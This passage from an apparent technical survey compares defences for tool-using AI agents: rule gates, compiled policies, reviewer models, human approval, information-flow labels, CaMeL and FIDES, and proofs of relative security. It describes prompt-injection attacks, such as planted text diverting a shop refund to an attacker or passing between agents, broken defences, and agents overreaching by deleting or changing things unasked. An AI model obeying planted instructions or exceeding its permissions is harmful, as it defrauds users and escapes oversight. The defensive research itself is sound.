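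The gates varied greatly in quality. Reddy and colleagues compared every rejected call with the correct sequence of actions for the task. They included a fifth gate, for basic economy fares, that was not in the main test. The last column gives the change in success rate when they removed that row's gate from the set of five.

| Gate | Calls rejected | Rightly | Wrongly | Effect of removing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
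| Cancellation eligibility | 161 | 161 | 0 | −2 points |
| Read before writing | 90 | 70 | 20 | +3 points |
| Baggage allowance | 42 | 2 | 40 | +3 points |
| Basic economy | 18 | 15 | 3 | +6 points |
| Passenger count | 9 | 9 | 0 | +4 points |

The removal test doesn't support Reddy and colleagues' conclusion that the cancellation gate was responsible for almost all of the gain. Removing that gate lowered the success rate by only 2 points, while the main set of four gates raised it by about 12. The cancellation gate was the most accurate of the gates that fired often and the only one whose removal lowered the success rate, but the other gates may have overlapped with it, or the differences may be noise. The baggage gate was wrong 40 times out of 42, and because it is deterministic, it will repeat those mistakes whenever the same calls come up.

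Gates helped little where they could catch few additional errors. In τ²-bench's retail tasks, the tools already reject most forbidden changes. With a set of retail gates, the agent succeeded in 37 of 64 runs, compared with 40 without them, largely because a bug in one gate blocked corrected calls that the tool would have accepted. On BFCL, a benchmark of tool calling, a gate that checked calls against the tools' schemas rejected nothing in 200 test cases. Most failures came from calls in the wrong order or from a mismatch in the system's state.

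Sometimes a correct rejection did not help the customer. In one airline task, the gate kept rejecting the agent's calls and prevented a forbidden change, but the agent never found a permitted plan and failed all five attempts.

A stronger model, GPT-5.2, improved from 61.2% to 71.6% with the same four gates. Reddy and colleagues call this result suggestive, since they did not repeat it and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.4 to 20.8 points. The model did worse on three tasks in which the gates intervened, so gates chosen for one model may block too much for another. The researchers tested the gates on the same 50 tasks each time and looked for a second suitable benchmark but found none. On eight tasks rich in policy violations, the gain was 30 points instead of 12. A company's gain would likewise depend on how often its agent attempts forbidden changes and how many of them its tools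 already reject.

### Delay and failure

Checking fixed rules adds little delay compared with the time the model takes. AEGIS added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. These figures include the trip to its server, which ran locally. Microsoft reports less than a millisecond for its toolkit, but that covers only the evaluation of the rules. Uchibeke's cloud service took a median of 53 milliseconds, not counting the network trip from the customer. The same check was slower on the local machine, at 174 milliseconds, because of the overhead of a separate Python process.

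The measurements cover different things, so they can't be used to rank the three systems. All of them are much shorter than the 1 to 30 seconds that Yuan and colleagues give as typical for a model's response. Checking twenty tool calls at 53 milliseconds each would add about one second to a task. Reddy and colleagues did not time their gates. Waiting for a person to review a call takes far longer, and AEGIS checks for the reviewer's answer only every two seconds.

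A developer also has to decide what happens when the check breaks. Reddy's gates let the call through if the gate's code crashes, which avoids false rejections in an experiment. Uchibeke's specification requires the call to fail if the authorisation service is unavailable. AEGIS flags a call as suspicious when its arguments are too large or too deeply nested to examine in full. Letting calls through would give an attacker a reason to look for inputs that crash the check. Refusing them stops all refunds during an outage, but the shop can issue those refunds the next day, while it may never recover a stolen one.

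## Who writes the rules and who judges the unclear cases

The shop's Cedar rule allows refunds below $200 because somebody at the shop chose that figure. If a customer returns a coat that cost $450, the gateway denies the refund, just as it denies the mistaken refund of $1,800. *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) states that "determinism is not the same as correctness", and a deterministic check enforces a rule whether or not the rule is right.

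So someone or something else has to decide whether to refund the coat. An employee can write a better rule in advance, or a model can derive rules from the shop's written returns policy. Once the agent has proposed the refund, a second model can review it, or a person can approve it.

### Policies that a program can enforce exactly

*From Alignment to Access Control* (Baracaldo, 2026) sorts policies by how precisely they are defined and how reliably a system enforces them. A *strict* policy, such as "send refunds only to the account that paid", is defined precisely enough for a program to test. A *fuzzy* policy, such as "refund faulty goods if the complaint seems genuine", requires judgement. *Hard* enforcement is deterministic, while *soft* enforcement relies on a model and may fail on any given call.

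Baracaldo recommends hard enforcement wherever the policy is strict enough for it. Fuzzy policies usually have to rely on soft enforcement. For example, a program can block a list of forbidden words exactly, but preventing hateful speech takes a classifier. Some aims require both kinds of enforcement, so it can make sense to run the word filter and the classifier together.

A strict policy should not exist only as a request in the prompt. Baracaldo calls this "Pretty Please" enforcement and blames it for the Replit deletion. It is popular because anyone can write any policy this way, including policies that code could have enforced. Baracaldo does not object to using such prompts to guide the model.

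The $200 limit has a different problem. The shop probably wants to stop the agent from giving away large sums by mistake, but that aim is too vague for a program to test, so the program tests the amount instead. This wrongly blocks the coat refund. Raising the limit to $500 would allow that refund, but also every mistaken or stolen refund below $500.

Formal policies can include exceptions for such cases. Some hospitals have "break-the-glass" rules, which let an emergency doctor open the chart of another doctor's patient. The shop could have a similar rule that sends refunds between $200 and $500 to a supervisor. Policies can also conflict, as when one forbids an agent to send email and another requires it to alert an emergency contact. With formal rules, an administrator can specify in advance which takes priority. According to Baracaldo, most systems that use policies written in ordinary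 language instead apply whichever policy most resembles the user's request.

### Rules written by people

People often write rules that are too broad, especially when they would otherwise be interrupted constantly. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lets users list shell commands that may run without a prompt. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of active command-line users had written such a rule by June 2026. It also reports that 5% allowed every command and another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python, which can run almost anything. These users are mostly developers, who should understand what they are allowing better than most people would.

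*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Some wrote policies in advance about which consequences to allow, but these policies blocked less overreach than having people approve each action or having a model review it. Approval also did poorly, because people explicitly approved most of the actions that overreached.

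Specialists make mistakes too, as Reddy's baggage gate showed. Writing each rule by hand takes time, and someone has to repeat the work whenever the policy changes.

### NOMOS: compiling a policy document into a gate

Many companies already have a written staff policy. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a compiler that turns such a document into a gate in four steps.

1. Ordinary code splits the document into clauses.
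2. A small open-weight model, Gemma 4 26B, proposes rules for each clause. It can only complete the phrase "block when", using a list of conditions that a person has prepared along with the code to test them. In earlier versions, the model wrote rules freely and sometimes reversed them, blocking the permitted case. The compiler runs this step five times and keeps the rules that a majority of runs produce.
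3. Ordinary code checks that each rule can work with the tools available, and repairs or rejects those that can't.
4. The compiler saves the remaining rules, each with the sentence it came from, and a report of everything it changed or rejected.

The third step matters most, because a gate will enforce a rule even if it is broken. One retail clause requires the agent to authenticate the customer before doing anything else. The model turned it into a rule that blocked every tool, including the two that perform authentication, until the customer was authenticated. This would have stalled every conversation, so the compiler exempted those two tools. In the airline domain, the model required the customer's confirmation for eight tools that only look things up or calculate. Other rules tested an argument that the tool did not have.

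For the airline tasks in τ²-bench, the model proposed 79 rules across five runs, counting repeats, and the compiler kept 10. For the retail tasks, the compiler kept 5 of 53. Defects of this kind affected 37% of the airline proposals and 13% of the retail ones. In a separate test without the verification step, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not function.

A rule can also work as written and still forbid the wrong thing. A telecom policy told agents to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. The model produced a rule against requesting payment while a bill was overdue, which is the only time an agent should request it. To catch such errors, NOMOS replays the rules over recordings of the agent working without a gate. This rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs, so NOMOS flagged it.

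While the agent runs, the gate allows or blocks each call using only facts from real tool results and the user's own messages. If an attacker plants a false claim that the user has approved a payment, the agent may repeat it, but this doesn't add an approval to the gate's records. Each approval covers one attempt, so an agent that retries a failed booking has to ask again. When a fact is missing, a rule that requires it blocks the call, but a rule that forbids it lets the call through, so the compiler generally writes clauses about confirmation and authorisation as requirements.

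The gate trusts the structured fields in tool results, which an attacker might be able to influence. Yu and colleagues give the example of an attacker who sends the user an unsolicited payment and so appears in the account's history as a known contact.

### What the NOMOS gate prevented and missed

Yu and colleagues measured violations with a separate set of hand-written rules. With the gate, the share of changes that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline agent and from 30.8% to 6.9% in retail. The rates without the gate depend on how one reads the policy's confirmation requirement. If a single "yes" can cover several announced changes, they were 36.8% for airline and 13.6% for retail.

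The airline agent succeeded in 47.6% of runs with the gate and 39.2% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. With the gate, the agent was significantly more consistent over two to four attempts at the same task. Retail success did not change significantly.

With Llama 3.3 70B as the agent's model, airline success rose much more, from 22.8% to 46.8%. But the agent made only 28 changes in 250 runs, and 117 runs succeeded, so at least 89 of the successful runs changed nothing. When doing nothing is so often correct, a benchmark makes any gate that blocks a lot look better than it is. The retail results are probably a better guide for the shop, because the agent made almost as many changes there with the gate as without it.

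The gate wrongly refused some permitted requests. The airline's policy forbids basic economy passengers from changing flights but lets them upgrade their cabin. The compiled rule blocked both actions because they use the same tool. The hand-written rules contained the same error, so the measurement counted some legitimate cabin changes as violations.

Missing rules are harder to notice. The compiler proposed rules from only 8 of the 12 sections of the retail policy. Of the 40 retail violations the gate let through, 21 involved two clauses it had no rule for. One of those clauses restricts which payment method can receive a refund, so the shop could compile its returns policy, get a working gate, and still send the $180 to the attacker. The researchers had not implemented that clause properly in their hand-written rules either, and found the gap only when they audited their measurements.

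AgentDojo has no written policies, so Yu and colleagues wrote a one-page policy for each of its four areas.

| Area | Attack success, no gate | Attack success, with gate | Utility, no gate | Utility, with gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 46.5% | 0.0% | 79.2% | 70.8% |
| Travel | 10.0% | 3.6% | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| Workspace | 7.3% | 0.0% | 87.5% | 65.0% |
| Slack | 70.5% | 0.0% | 90.5% | 14.3% |

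The utility columns are for runs without an attack. The gate made the agent nearly useless in Slack because the main rule permits actions only on people, channels and links that the user has named. To summarise an article that a colleague posted, the agent must open a link it found by reading, and attacks rely on the same behaviour. In banking, the user usually names the payee or has paid them before, so the rule reduces utility less. The gate still blocked payment of a genuine bill whose account number appeared only in the bill.

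In 8 of 288 attacked banking runs, the agent followed a planted instruction to pay somebody the user had paid before. The policy allows these payments, so the 0.0% for banking doesn't include them. With Llama, such payments occurred in 11 of 140 runs and totaled $41,250.

The source of a policy also affects what it can prevent. On the same banking tasks, Progent allowed 5.6% of attacks and had a utility of 62.5%. In its automatic mode, a model writes the policy from the user's request when the task begins and updates it during the task. In another system, Sapien, policies are also written during the task. A request to pay a bill "like last month" names no account, so Progent had no basis for excluding the attacker's account, whereas the bank's policy on known payees applies however the customer words the request.

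NOMOS is proprietary, so outsiders can't rerun the compiler. But Yu and colleagues published every rule the gate enforced, which lets readers see that the refund clause is missing.

### ActGov: checking rules with a solver

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ActGov*, go further in checking the rules before use. A model drafts them from the tools' specifications, records of harmless tasks, and attacks that earlier drafts failed to stop. The researchers also specify safety requirements, such as never sending data to an outside address because of planted text. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exhaustively, then searches for a counterexample:

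∃ *r*, *v*: *P*(*r*, *v*) and not *A*(*r*, *v*)

Here *r* is a possible combination of facts about a call, *v* is the decision to allow or deny it, *P* holds if the rules produce that decision, and *A* holds if the decision meets the safety requirement. If the solver finds a counterexample, the model revises the rules. If none exists, administrators review the rules before use. Some rules handle uncertain cases by requiring a further step, such as the user's approval.

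The proof covers the rules but not the facts they are applied to. When the agent runs, a model fills in some of those facts, including whether an argument came from an untrusted source. If the model labels the attacker's account as the customer's, a correct rule will produce the wrong decision. NOMOS avoids this weakness by using only conditions that ordinary code can test, which also limits the policies it can express.

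ActGov did well on the benchmarks used to develop its rules. No attack in the AgentDojo test succeeded with any of the four models running the agent. On AgentDyn, a newer benchmark in which legitimate tasks often depend on instructions from third parties, at most 0.7% of attacks succeeded, compared with 3.6% to 11.1% without a defence. Utility fell by 4 to 14 percentage points on AgentDojo and by 0 to 17 points on AgentDyn. Progent completed far fewer AgentDyn tasks, between 3% and 22%. The researchers developed the rules on half of the attack cases and tested them on the other half. Each case pairs a user task with an attack, so the same task could appear in both halves.

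Rules developed on AgentDojo worked badly on AgentDyn. An agent using them completed 10% of AgentDyn's tasks, compared with 60% with AgentDyn's own rules and 77% with no defence. No attacks succeeded, because most unfamiliar calls were refused. A company that adds tools or takes on a new kind of work should expect the same problem and budget for revising its rules.

The researchers also tested versions without human review, and utility on AgentDyn fell to between 28% and 53%, depending on which model drafted the rules. These versions also had fewer rounds of revision and less data, so the results don't show how much the reviewers contributed.

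### A second model that reviews each call

A model can also apply a policy directly. Ravindran and Deochake gave the same structured facts to three implementations of one policy: logic rules, ordinary code with hand-written conditions (which they call heuristics), and an open-weight language model, gpt-oss-120b. All three made the right decision in each of 20 scenarios, such as reading a database and then updating an outside service. The researchers designed the rules and scenarios together, so the perfect scores mainly show that all three implement the same policy.

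The results for weakened versions are more informative. Without explicit rules in its prompt, the model got 15 of 20 cases right, blocking four legitimate ones and allowing one dangerous one. The ordinary code fell to 16 without its conditions on combinations of tools, and to 12 in a simpler version. How complete the policy was therefore mattered more than what applied it. Ravindran and Deochake did not weaken the logic rules in the same way, so the comparison doesn't show whether those would lose less accuracy.

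In a separate test, the three versions had to decide which of 16 tools to admit. Half of the tools were malicious copies with unchanged descriptions. Given each tool's description and observed behaviour, all three got 14 right. Adding an analysis of the source code made them worse, because harmless tools with powerful features then looked dangerous. The logic rules and the model got 13 right, and the ordinary code got 11.

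The best reason to use a reviewing model is that it can judge intent in cases that no rule covers. In an example from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a user asks an agent to "cancel my job". The agent picks the job with the most similar name on a shared cluster and tries to delete it. The user's credentials may permit the deletion, but a reviewer can recognise that the user never identified that job.

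Auto mode, which Anthropic introduced in March 2026, sends shell commands and other risky calls to such a reviewer. A first stage answers only yes or no and blocks uncertain calls. If it blocks a call, a second stage reasons about the call before deciding. On 10,000 real tool calls from Anthropic's staff, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones, and the two together blocked 0.4%. The two stages also missed about nine (17%) of 52 real actions in which an agent had overreached. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

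The two main weaknesses of reviewing models are that they are probabilistic and that they may read the same poisoned text that misled the agent. Anthropic reduces the second risk by giving the reviewer only the user's messages and the proposed calls, without tool results or the agent's explanations. In the shop, that reviewer would see the employee's request to settle the ticket and a proposed refund to some account number. It could not tell whether the account was the customer's or the attacker's, because the agent got both account numbers from tool results.

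Reviewers and filters that do read untrusted text are more exposed to attack. *The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 paper by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, reports breaking twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, with success rates above 90% for most of them. Baracaldo also cites an attack called FragFuse, which got past three guards that use a model to enforce access rules.

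A fallible reviewer can still prevent many attacks. In tests that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, planted instructions succeeded in 19.03% of attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol when OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, ran with full access. Codex's reviewing mode reduced that to 5.83%. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but the reviewer had almost nothing to stop, because only about 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without auto mode.

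Yu and colleagues built a reviewer that reads the whole conversation before each change and compared it with the NOMOS gate. Task success was about the same, but the average airline conversation took 37.1 seconds with the reviewer and 21.3 with the gate. When they used a smaller, local model as the reviewer, the agent succeeded in all five attempts on 16% of tasks, compared with 32% with the gate.

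They also asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to judge 159 changes that their hand-written rules had already classified. The model and the rules disagreed on 77. In 30 of those cases, the transcript proved the model wrong. For example, it judged that a booking made 23 hours earlier had missed a 24-hour cancellation window. Another 43 disagreements were about what the policy meant, such as whether one "yes" covers several changes. A better model wouldn't settle those, because the airline never decided what its policy means in such cases.

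### A person who approves each call

Human approval of unclear cases may be less safe than it looks, because people often approve without reading. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users accept 97% of permission prompts, up from 93% in its earlier account. This figure alone is weak evidence of careless approval, because most of the commands are harmless. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they seem to read some requests more closely than others.

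To test whether people pay attention to permission prompts, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work on a coding task and replaced one prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers didn't know that the study was measuring their approvals. 143 testers (13.6%) blocked the command, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers blocked about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

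Anthropic has a commercial interest in the comparison. The testers had no code of their own to lose, so developers at work may be more careful, but that would not explain why the same kind of tester did so much worse after 50 prompts. Anthropic also found serious unintended harm in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. This evidence is weaker because it covers only sessions that a safety system had already flagged, and because users had chosen their own mode.

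Independent studies also point to fatigue. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke et al., 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who didn't, so awareness of the risk doesn't seem to be enough to prevent it.

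*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of agent-written code. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments. Their approval rate for human-written code fell over the same period. Reviewing finished code is a different task from approving a tool call, but the pattern is similar.

Some permission prompts also give people little information to judge by. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those 105, the user had let actions run without prompts, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not its effect. Approving `python3 setup.py`, for instance, allows whatever that script contains. Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, make the same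 objection to permission prompts in general.

Vendors responded in 2026 by asking users for approval less often. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August, and announced in October that it would do the same in most of its other apps. Auto mode ignores users' broadest allow rules. It goes back to asking the user after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

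Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They suggest that the remaining approval prompts show what an action will change and whether the user can reverse it. They also advise against having tools treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because the user may just be tired.

Requiring approval doesn't ensure that anyone reads the request before agreeing to it. Missing confirmations accounted for 61% of the NOMOS gate's refusals in the airline tasks and 84% in retail. A model played the customer in those tests, so the results don't measure how carefully real customers would read before agreeing.

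The refund for the $450 coat is better suited to human approval than a developer's fiftieth shell command. A supervisor might get only a few such requests a day, each showing the order, the amount, the account that paid and the account that will receive the money. None of these studies tested that arrangement, but it avoids the conditions in which people did worst. The limit also determines how many requests the supervisor receives, so the shop should base it on how many refunds one person can check properly as well as how much money it can afford to lose.

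## Checking where the data behind a tool call came from

The supervisor doesn't review the $180 refund to the attacker's account because it is below the limit. The only thing wrong with the call is that the account number came from the attachment. If the harness labels each value with its source, a check can refuse any `issue_refund` call whose account number didn't come from the order record. SudoBench showed that a list of permitted actions can't replace these labels, because the action is the same whether the account number came from the order record or the attachment.

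Labelling a value is easy when a tool returns it, but keeping the label accurate is harder because a model computes its output from everything in its input. Once a model has read an attachment, for example, any account number it writes could have come from that attachment. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) therefore gives whatever a model writes the combined label of everything it has read.

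### How labels combine

This technique, information-flow control, dates from the 1970s. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes the two most common kinds of label. An *integrity* label marks data as trusted or untrusted, and a result based on any untrusted data is untrusted. A *confidentiality* label marks data as public or secret, or, in a finer version, lists the people who may read it. A result based on several sources may go only to people who may read all of them.

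Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example without an attacker. Alex asks an agent to answer the emails in an inbox. One email, from Priya, previews the quarterly sales. Another is from Marco, who is curious about the figures but isn't allowed to have them yet. Once the agent has read both, anything it writes has the label

{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

so it can't send a reply to Marco without asking Alex.

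Costa and colleagues build two policies on these labels. The first allows a consequential action only if the call and its arguments are trusted. The second allows data to leave only if everyone who will receive it is permitted to read it. The second policy limits what an attacker can learn, but by itself it doesn't stop the attacker from steering the agent.

An ordinary agent couldn't do the shop's work under the first policy. It has to read the ticket, and every call it proposes after that is untrusted, so the check would block legitimate refunds along with the fraudulent one. The designs below avoid this by keeping untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions.

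### CaMeL

In April 2023, Willison proposed splitting an agent into two models. A *privileged* model receives the user's request and can use tools, but never reads untrusted content. A *quarantined* model reads that content but has no tools. Researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere found a gap in this design and published CaMeL in 2025, which closes it.

Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the gap with the researchers' example. A user asks an agent to send Bob a document, and Bob's email address is in some meeting notes. The quarantined model extracts the address from the notes, so text planted there can make it return the attacker's address instead. The privileged model then sends the document to the attacker without having read the planted text.

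CaMeL has the privileged model write a complete program before anything reads untrusted content. Suppose the shop's employee asks the agent to refund order A-1042 to the account that the customer gives in the ticket. The program might look like this:

```
ticket = read_ticket(order="A-1042")
order = look_up_order("A-1042")
account = query_quarantined_llm(
    "Find the account for the refund in [ticket]",
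    output_schema=AccountNumber,
)
issue_refund(order="A-1042", amount=order.amount, account=account)
send_email(to=order.email, body="Your refund is on its way.")
```

A special interpreter runs the program, which is written in a restricted version of Python. The first line stores the ticket in a variable, and the privileged model never receives the ticket's text. The second line fetches the order record. The quarantined model then reads the ticket and the attachment, and the planted text may well cause it to return the attacker's account number. But it can return only an account number and cannot call tools.

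The interpreter tracks which values each variable came from, so it has a record that `account` came from `ticket`. Before it runs `issue_refund`, it checks the shop's policy, which requires an account from the order record. The attacker's number fails this check, and CaMeL either refuses the call or asks the employee. Asking makes more sense here, because the policy also flags legitimate refunds to a new card.

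If the employee had asked for a refund to the original account, the program would have used `order.account`, and the attacker's number would not have reached the refund call. Even without a policy, the fixed program prevents planted text from adding a second refund or another email, but the text can still change a value that the program takes from the ticket.

The division also has a privacy benefit. Extracting an account number is easier than writing the program, so the quarantined model can be small enough to run on the shop's own computers. The company that hosts the privileged model then never receives the customer's ticket.

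### What CaMeL costs

In the researchers' own 2025 tests on AgentDojo, CaMeL solved 77% of tasks with its security guarantees, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. It also made the agent slower. CaMeL's programs are usually longer than ordinary tool calls, and *ToolFence*, which tested an adapted version of the official code, found CaMeL significantly slower than defences that filter text or change the prompt.

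*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL on newer models, in systems where one agent delegates work to several others. The tests used no security policies, so any loss of utility came from CaMeL's design and not from refused calls. On AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of multi-step professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 points across five models. For the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the average loss was 13.4 points.

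The difficulty arises partly because the model has to write code to process a tool's output before it has seen any. The researchers had to add a full description of each tool's output format, which the original CaMeL tests also included. They consider writing these descriptions a modest, one-time job for each set of tools.

On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, CaMeL reduced the attack success rate from 36.1% to 0.5% for GPT-4.1 and from 24.6% to 0.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, so this test can't show how much CaMeL would help it. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating this result as evidence of general robustness, since adaptive attackers may still succeed.

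All the attacks that still worked crossed from one agent to another. In the researchers' demonstration, a user asks for a summary of job applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack. Three agents, each running CaMeL, share the task. The first reads the database, the second coordinates the work, and the third sends messages. The database contains a planted instruction to email the data to an outsider. This instruction doesn't affect the first two agents' programs, but the coordinator puts the summary into its request to the third agent, which treats the whole request as coming from its user. The third agent's privileged model therefore reads the planted instruction and adds the email to its program.

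The researchers prove that any such system with more than one agent and an untrusted data source has this weakness if agents can pass results in their requests. Their fix, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately. Its interpreter blocks any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the data keeps its labels when it moves to the next agent. No attack succeeded against multi-CaMeL, and it lowered utility on AssetOpsBench by a further 3.2 points on average.

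### FIDES

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues developed at Microsoft, keeps the usual loop in which a model chooses one action at a time. When a tool returns data that is less trusted than what the model has already read, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. In the shop, the model might see the ticket's number and date, with variable names in place of the customer's message and the attachment.

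The model can pass a variable to a tool without reading the variable's contents, and a policy can treat each argument differently. For example, the shop could allow untrusted text in the body of an email but require a trusted account number for a refund.

Sometimes the model needs to know something about the hidden text to continue, such as whether the customer wants a refund or a replacement. FIDES can ask a quarantined model and restrict the answer to yes or no, or to a fixed list. An attacker can still cause a wrong answer, but one bit is too little to carry an instruction. A policy can therefore let the agent act on such an answer even though its source is untrusted. The AgentDojo tests did not use this feature.

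In those tests, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent using GPT-4o. With FIDES but no policies, 21 succeeded, because the model could still open the hidden variables. With the same policies applied to both agents, no attack succeeded against either, but FIDES completed more tasks.

| AgentDojo, GPT-4o, no attack | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policies | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
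| Ordinary agent, with policies | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with policies | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |
| Share of tasks whose actions depend on data the agent reads | 5.0% | 10.0% | 43.8% | 42.9% |

Averaged over the four areas, FIDES completed 50% of tasks, while the ordinary agent completed 42% with policies and 84% without them. The 8-point gain that Costa and colleagues report is therefore over an agent under the same restrictions. Relative to the agent without policies, the guarantee lowered task completion by about 34 points. Some of that drop was due to GPT-4o, which often confused variable names. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, raised FIDES's travel score from 41% to 68% and doubled its average advantage to 16 points.

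A better model can't recover all of the loss. Many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, such as paying a bill. Reading the file makes the agent's context untrusted, so the policy blocks the payment, as intended.

### Six design patterns

CaMeL and FIDES are both elaborate versions of a simpler principle that Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) argue for in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*: once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger a consequential action. They doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees with current language models, so each of their six patterns restricts what an agent can do.

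| Pattern | How it works | What it gives up or leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never receives their results | The agent can't respond to what it finds |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading any data | The plan can't change, and planted text can still alter the content of a call |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns something simple, such as yes or no | Detail is lost, and a document can still get itself misclassified |
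| Dual LLM | The planning model handles untrusted data only by name | The planner can't read the data, and an extracted value may be false |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a whole program in advance, as in CaMeL | Planted text can still alter what the program sends |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | The reply can't draw on the user's wording, and the pattern stops only some attacks by users |

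For a customer service chatbot, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest the first and last patterns. Their action-selector example can send a customer a link to the latest order or to the payment settings. This chatbot is very hard to misuse, but it couldn't settle the shop's ticket, which requires reading a complaint and then paying out money. For booking assistants, which also act on what they read, they suggest the dual LLM and code-then-execute patterns.

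### Relative security

Benchmarks can show that known attacks fail, but not that every attack will. A proof could show this if it started from a suitable definition of security. The classical definition, *noninterference*, requires that nothing an attacker receives depends on the user's private data. This rules out useful agents, such as one that shares its user's free times with anyone who requests a meeting.

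*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) instead compares the agent with a *reference agent*. Both follow the same plan, fixed before either reads untrusted content, and both run under the same policy check, which Dongol calls a *monitor*. The only difference is that the reference agent's model never obeys untrusted content, while the real agent's model may obey any instruction the attacker puts there.

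An agent leaks the difference between two sets of private data, *s*₁ and *s*₂, if the attacker sends the same input in both cases but observes different results. The agent is *relatively secure* if, for every such leak, some attacker input would make the reference agent leak the same difference. An attacker who tricks the calendar assistant into sending the user's calendar has gained nothing new, because a genuine meeting request would also have obtained it. If the attacker gets a password reset code that the plan never sends, the agent is not relatively secure.

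Dongol uses another example to show that the definition is weaker than it may sound. Suppose the reference agent tells anyone whether a guess at a secret is right, and an injection makes the real agent send the whole secret. The real agent still counts as relatively secure, because for any two secrets there is a guess that the reference agent would answer differently. It is not secure under a stricter version of the definition, in which the reference agent's input can't depend on the secret.

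When the agent first reads untrusted content, a monitor called a *fence* withdraws every tool an injection could call. Dongol's main theorem is that an agent with a fence is relatively secure whatever its plan and whatever text its model treats as instructions. The proof assumes that each injection causes a single call, that the points at which the model follows injected instructions are fixed in advance, and that the agent never gets the tools back. Isabelle, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, checked this theorem and the others.

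A fence around `issue_refund` would stop the diverted refund, but also every other refund that depends on reading a ticket. Relative security doesn't reflect the lost utility because the reference agent has the same fence, so a developer still has to measure utility separately.

### Which designs pass

Relative security covers only leaks, so it does not cover the diverted refund, which leaks nothing. A second paper, *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026), therefore defines *relative integrity*, which concerns actions. An agent has relative integrity if any sequence of actions that an attacker can cause is one the reference agent could also have produced, given the same trusted inputs but possibly different untrusted content. The two papers evaluate small models of common defences (25 in the first paper) against particular attacks or whole classes of attacks.

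| Defence | No new leaks | No new actions | Reason or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fence at the first untrusted read | Passes | Passes | Also blocks the plan's own later use of those tools |
| Locking the tools after that read | Fails | Fails | The injected call can come before the lock |
| User approves the next use of a tool | Fails | Fails | The injected call can use up the approval |
| User approves the exact call | Passes | Passes | An attacker who can time the messages may still learn something |
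| List of permitted web addresses | Passes | Fails | An injection can still cause an unplanned visit to a permitted address |
| Marking untrusted text for the model | Fails | Fails | The model may obey it anyway |
| Two models without labels | Fails | Passes | The quarantined model can put private data into a planned reply |
| Two models with CaMeL-style labels | Passes | Passes | In the example, the check also refuses the honest reply |

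The pass for permitted addresses covers only the two attacks in the model. A different injection could make the agent visit a permitted address if a secret has one value and a forbidden address if it has another. An attacker who noticed whether the visit happened would learn the secret.

A similar trick works against labels that track only data. In another of Dongol's examples, the plan asks the quarantined model a question and sends the attacker 1 or 0 depending on the answer. Both numbers are public constants, so they pass the check, but a manipulated answer can depend on the user's private notes. Costa and colleagues accept the same risk in FIDES because they found that blocking such indirect leaks would rule out too many tool calls. CaMeL has a strict mode meant to prevent these leaks, but Dongol has not yet analysed that mode.

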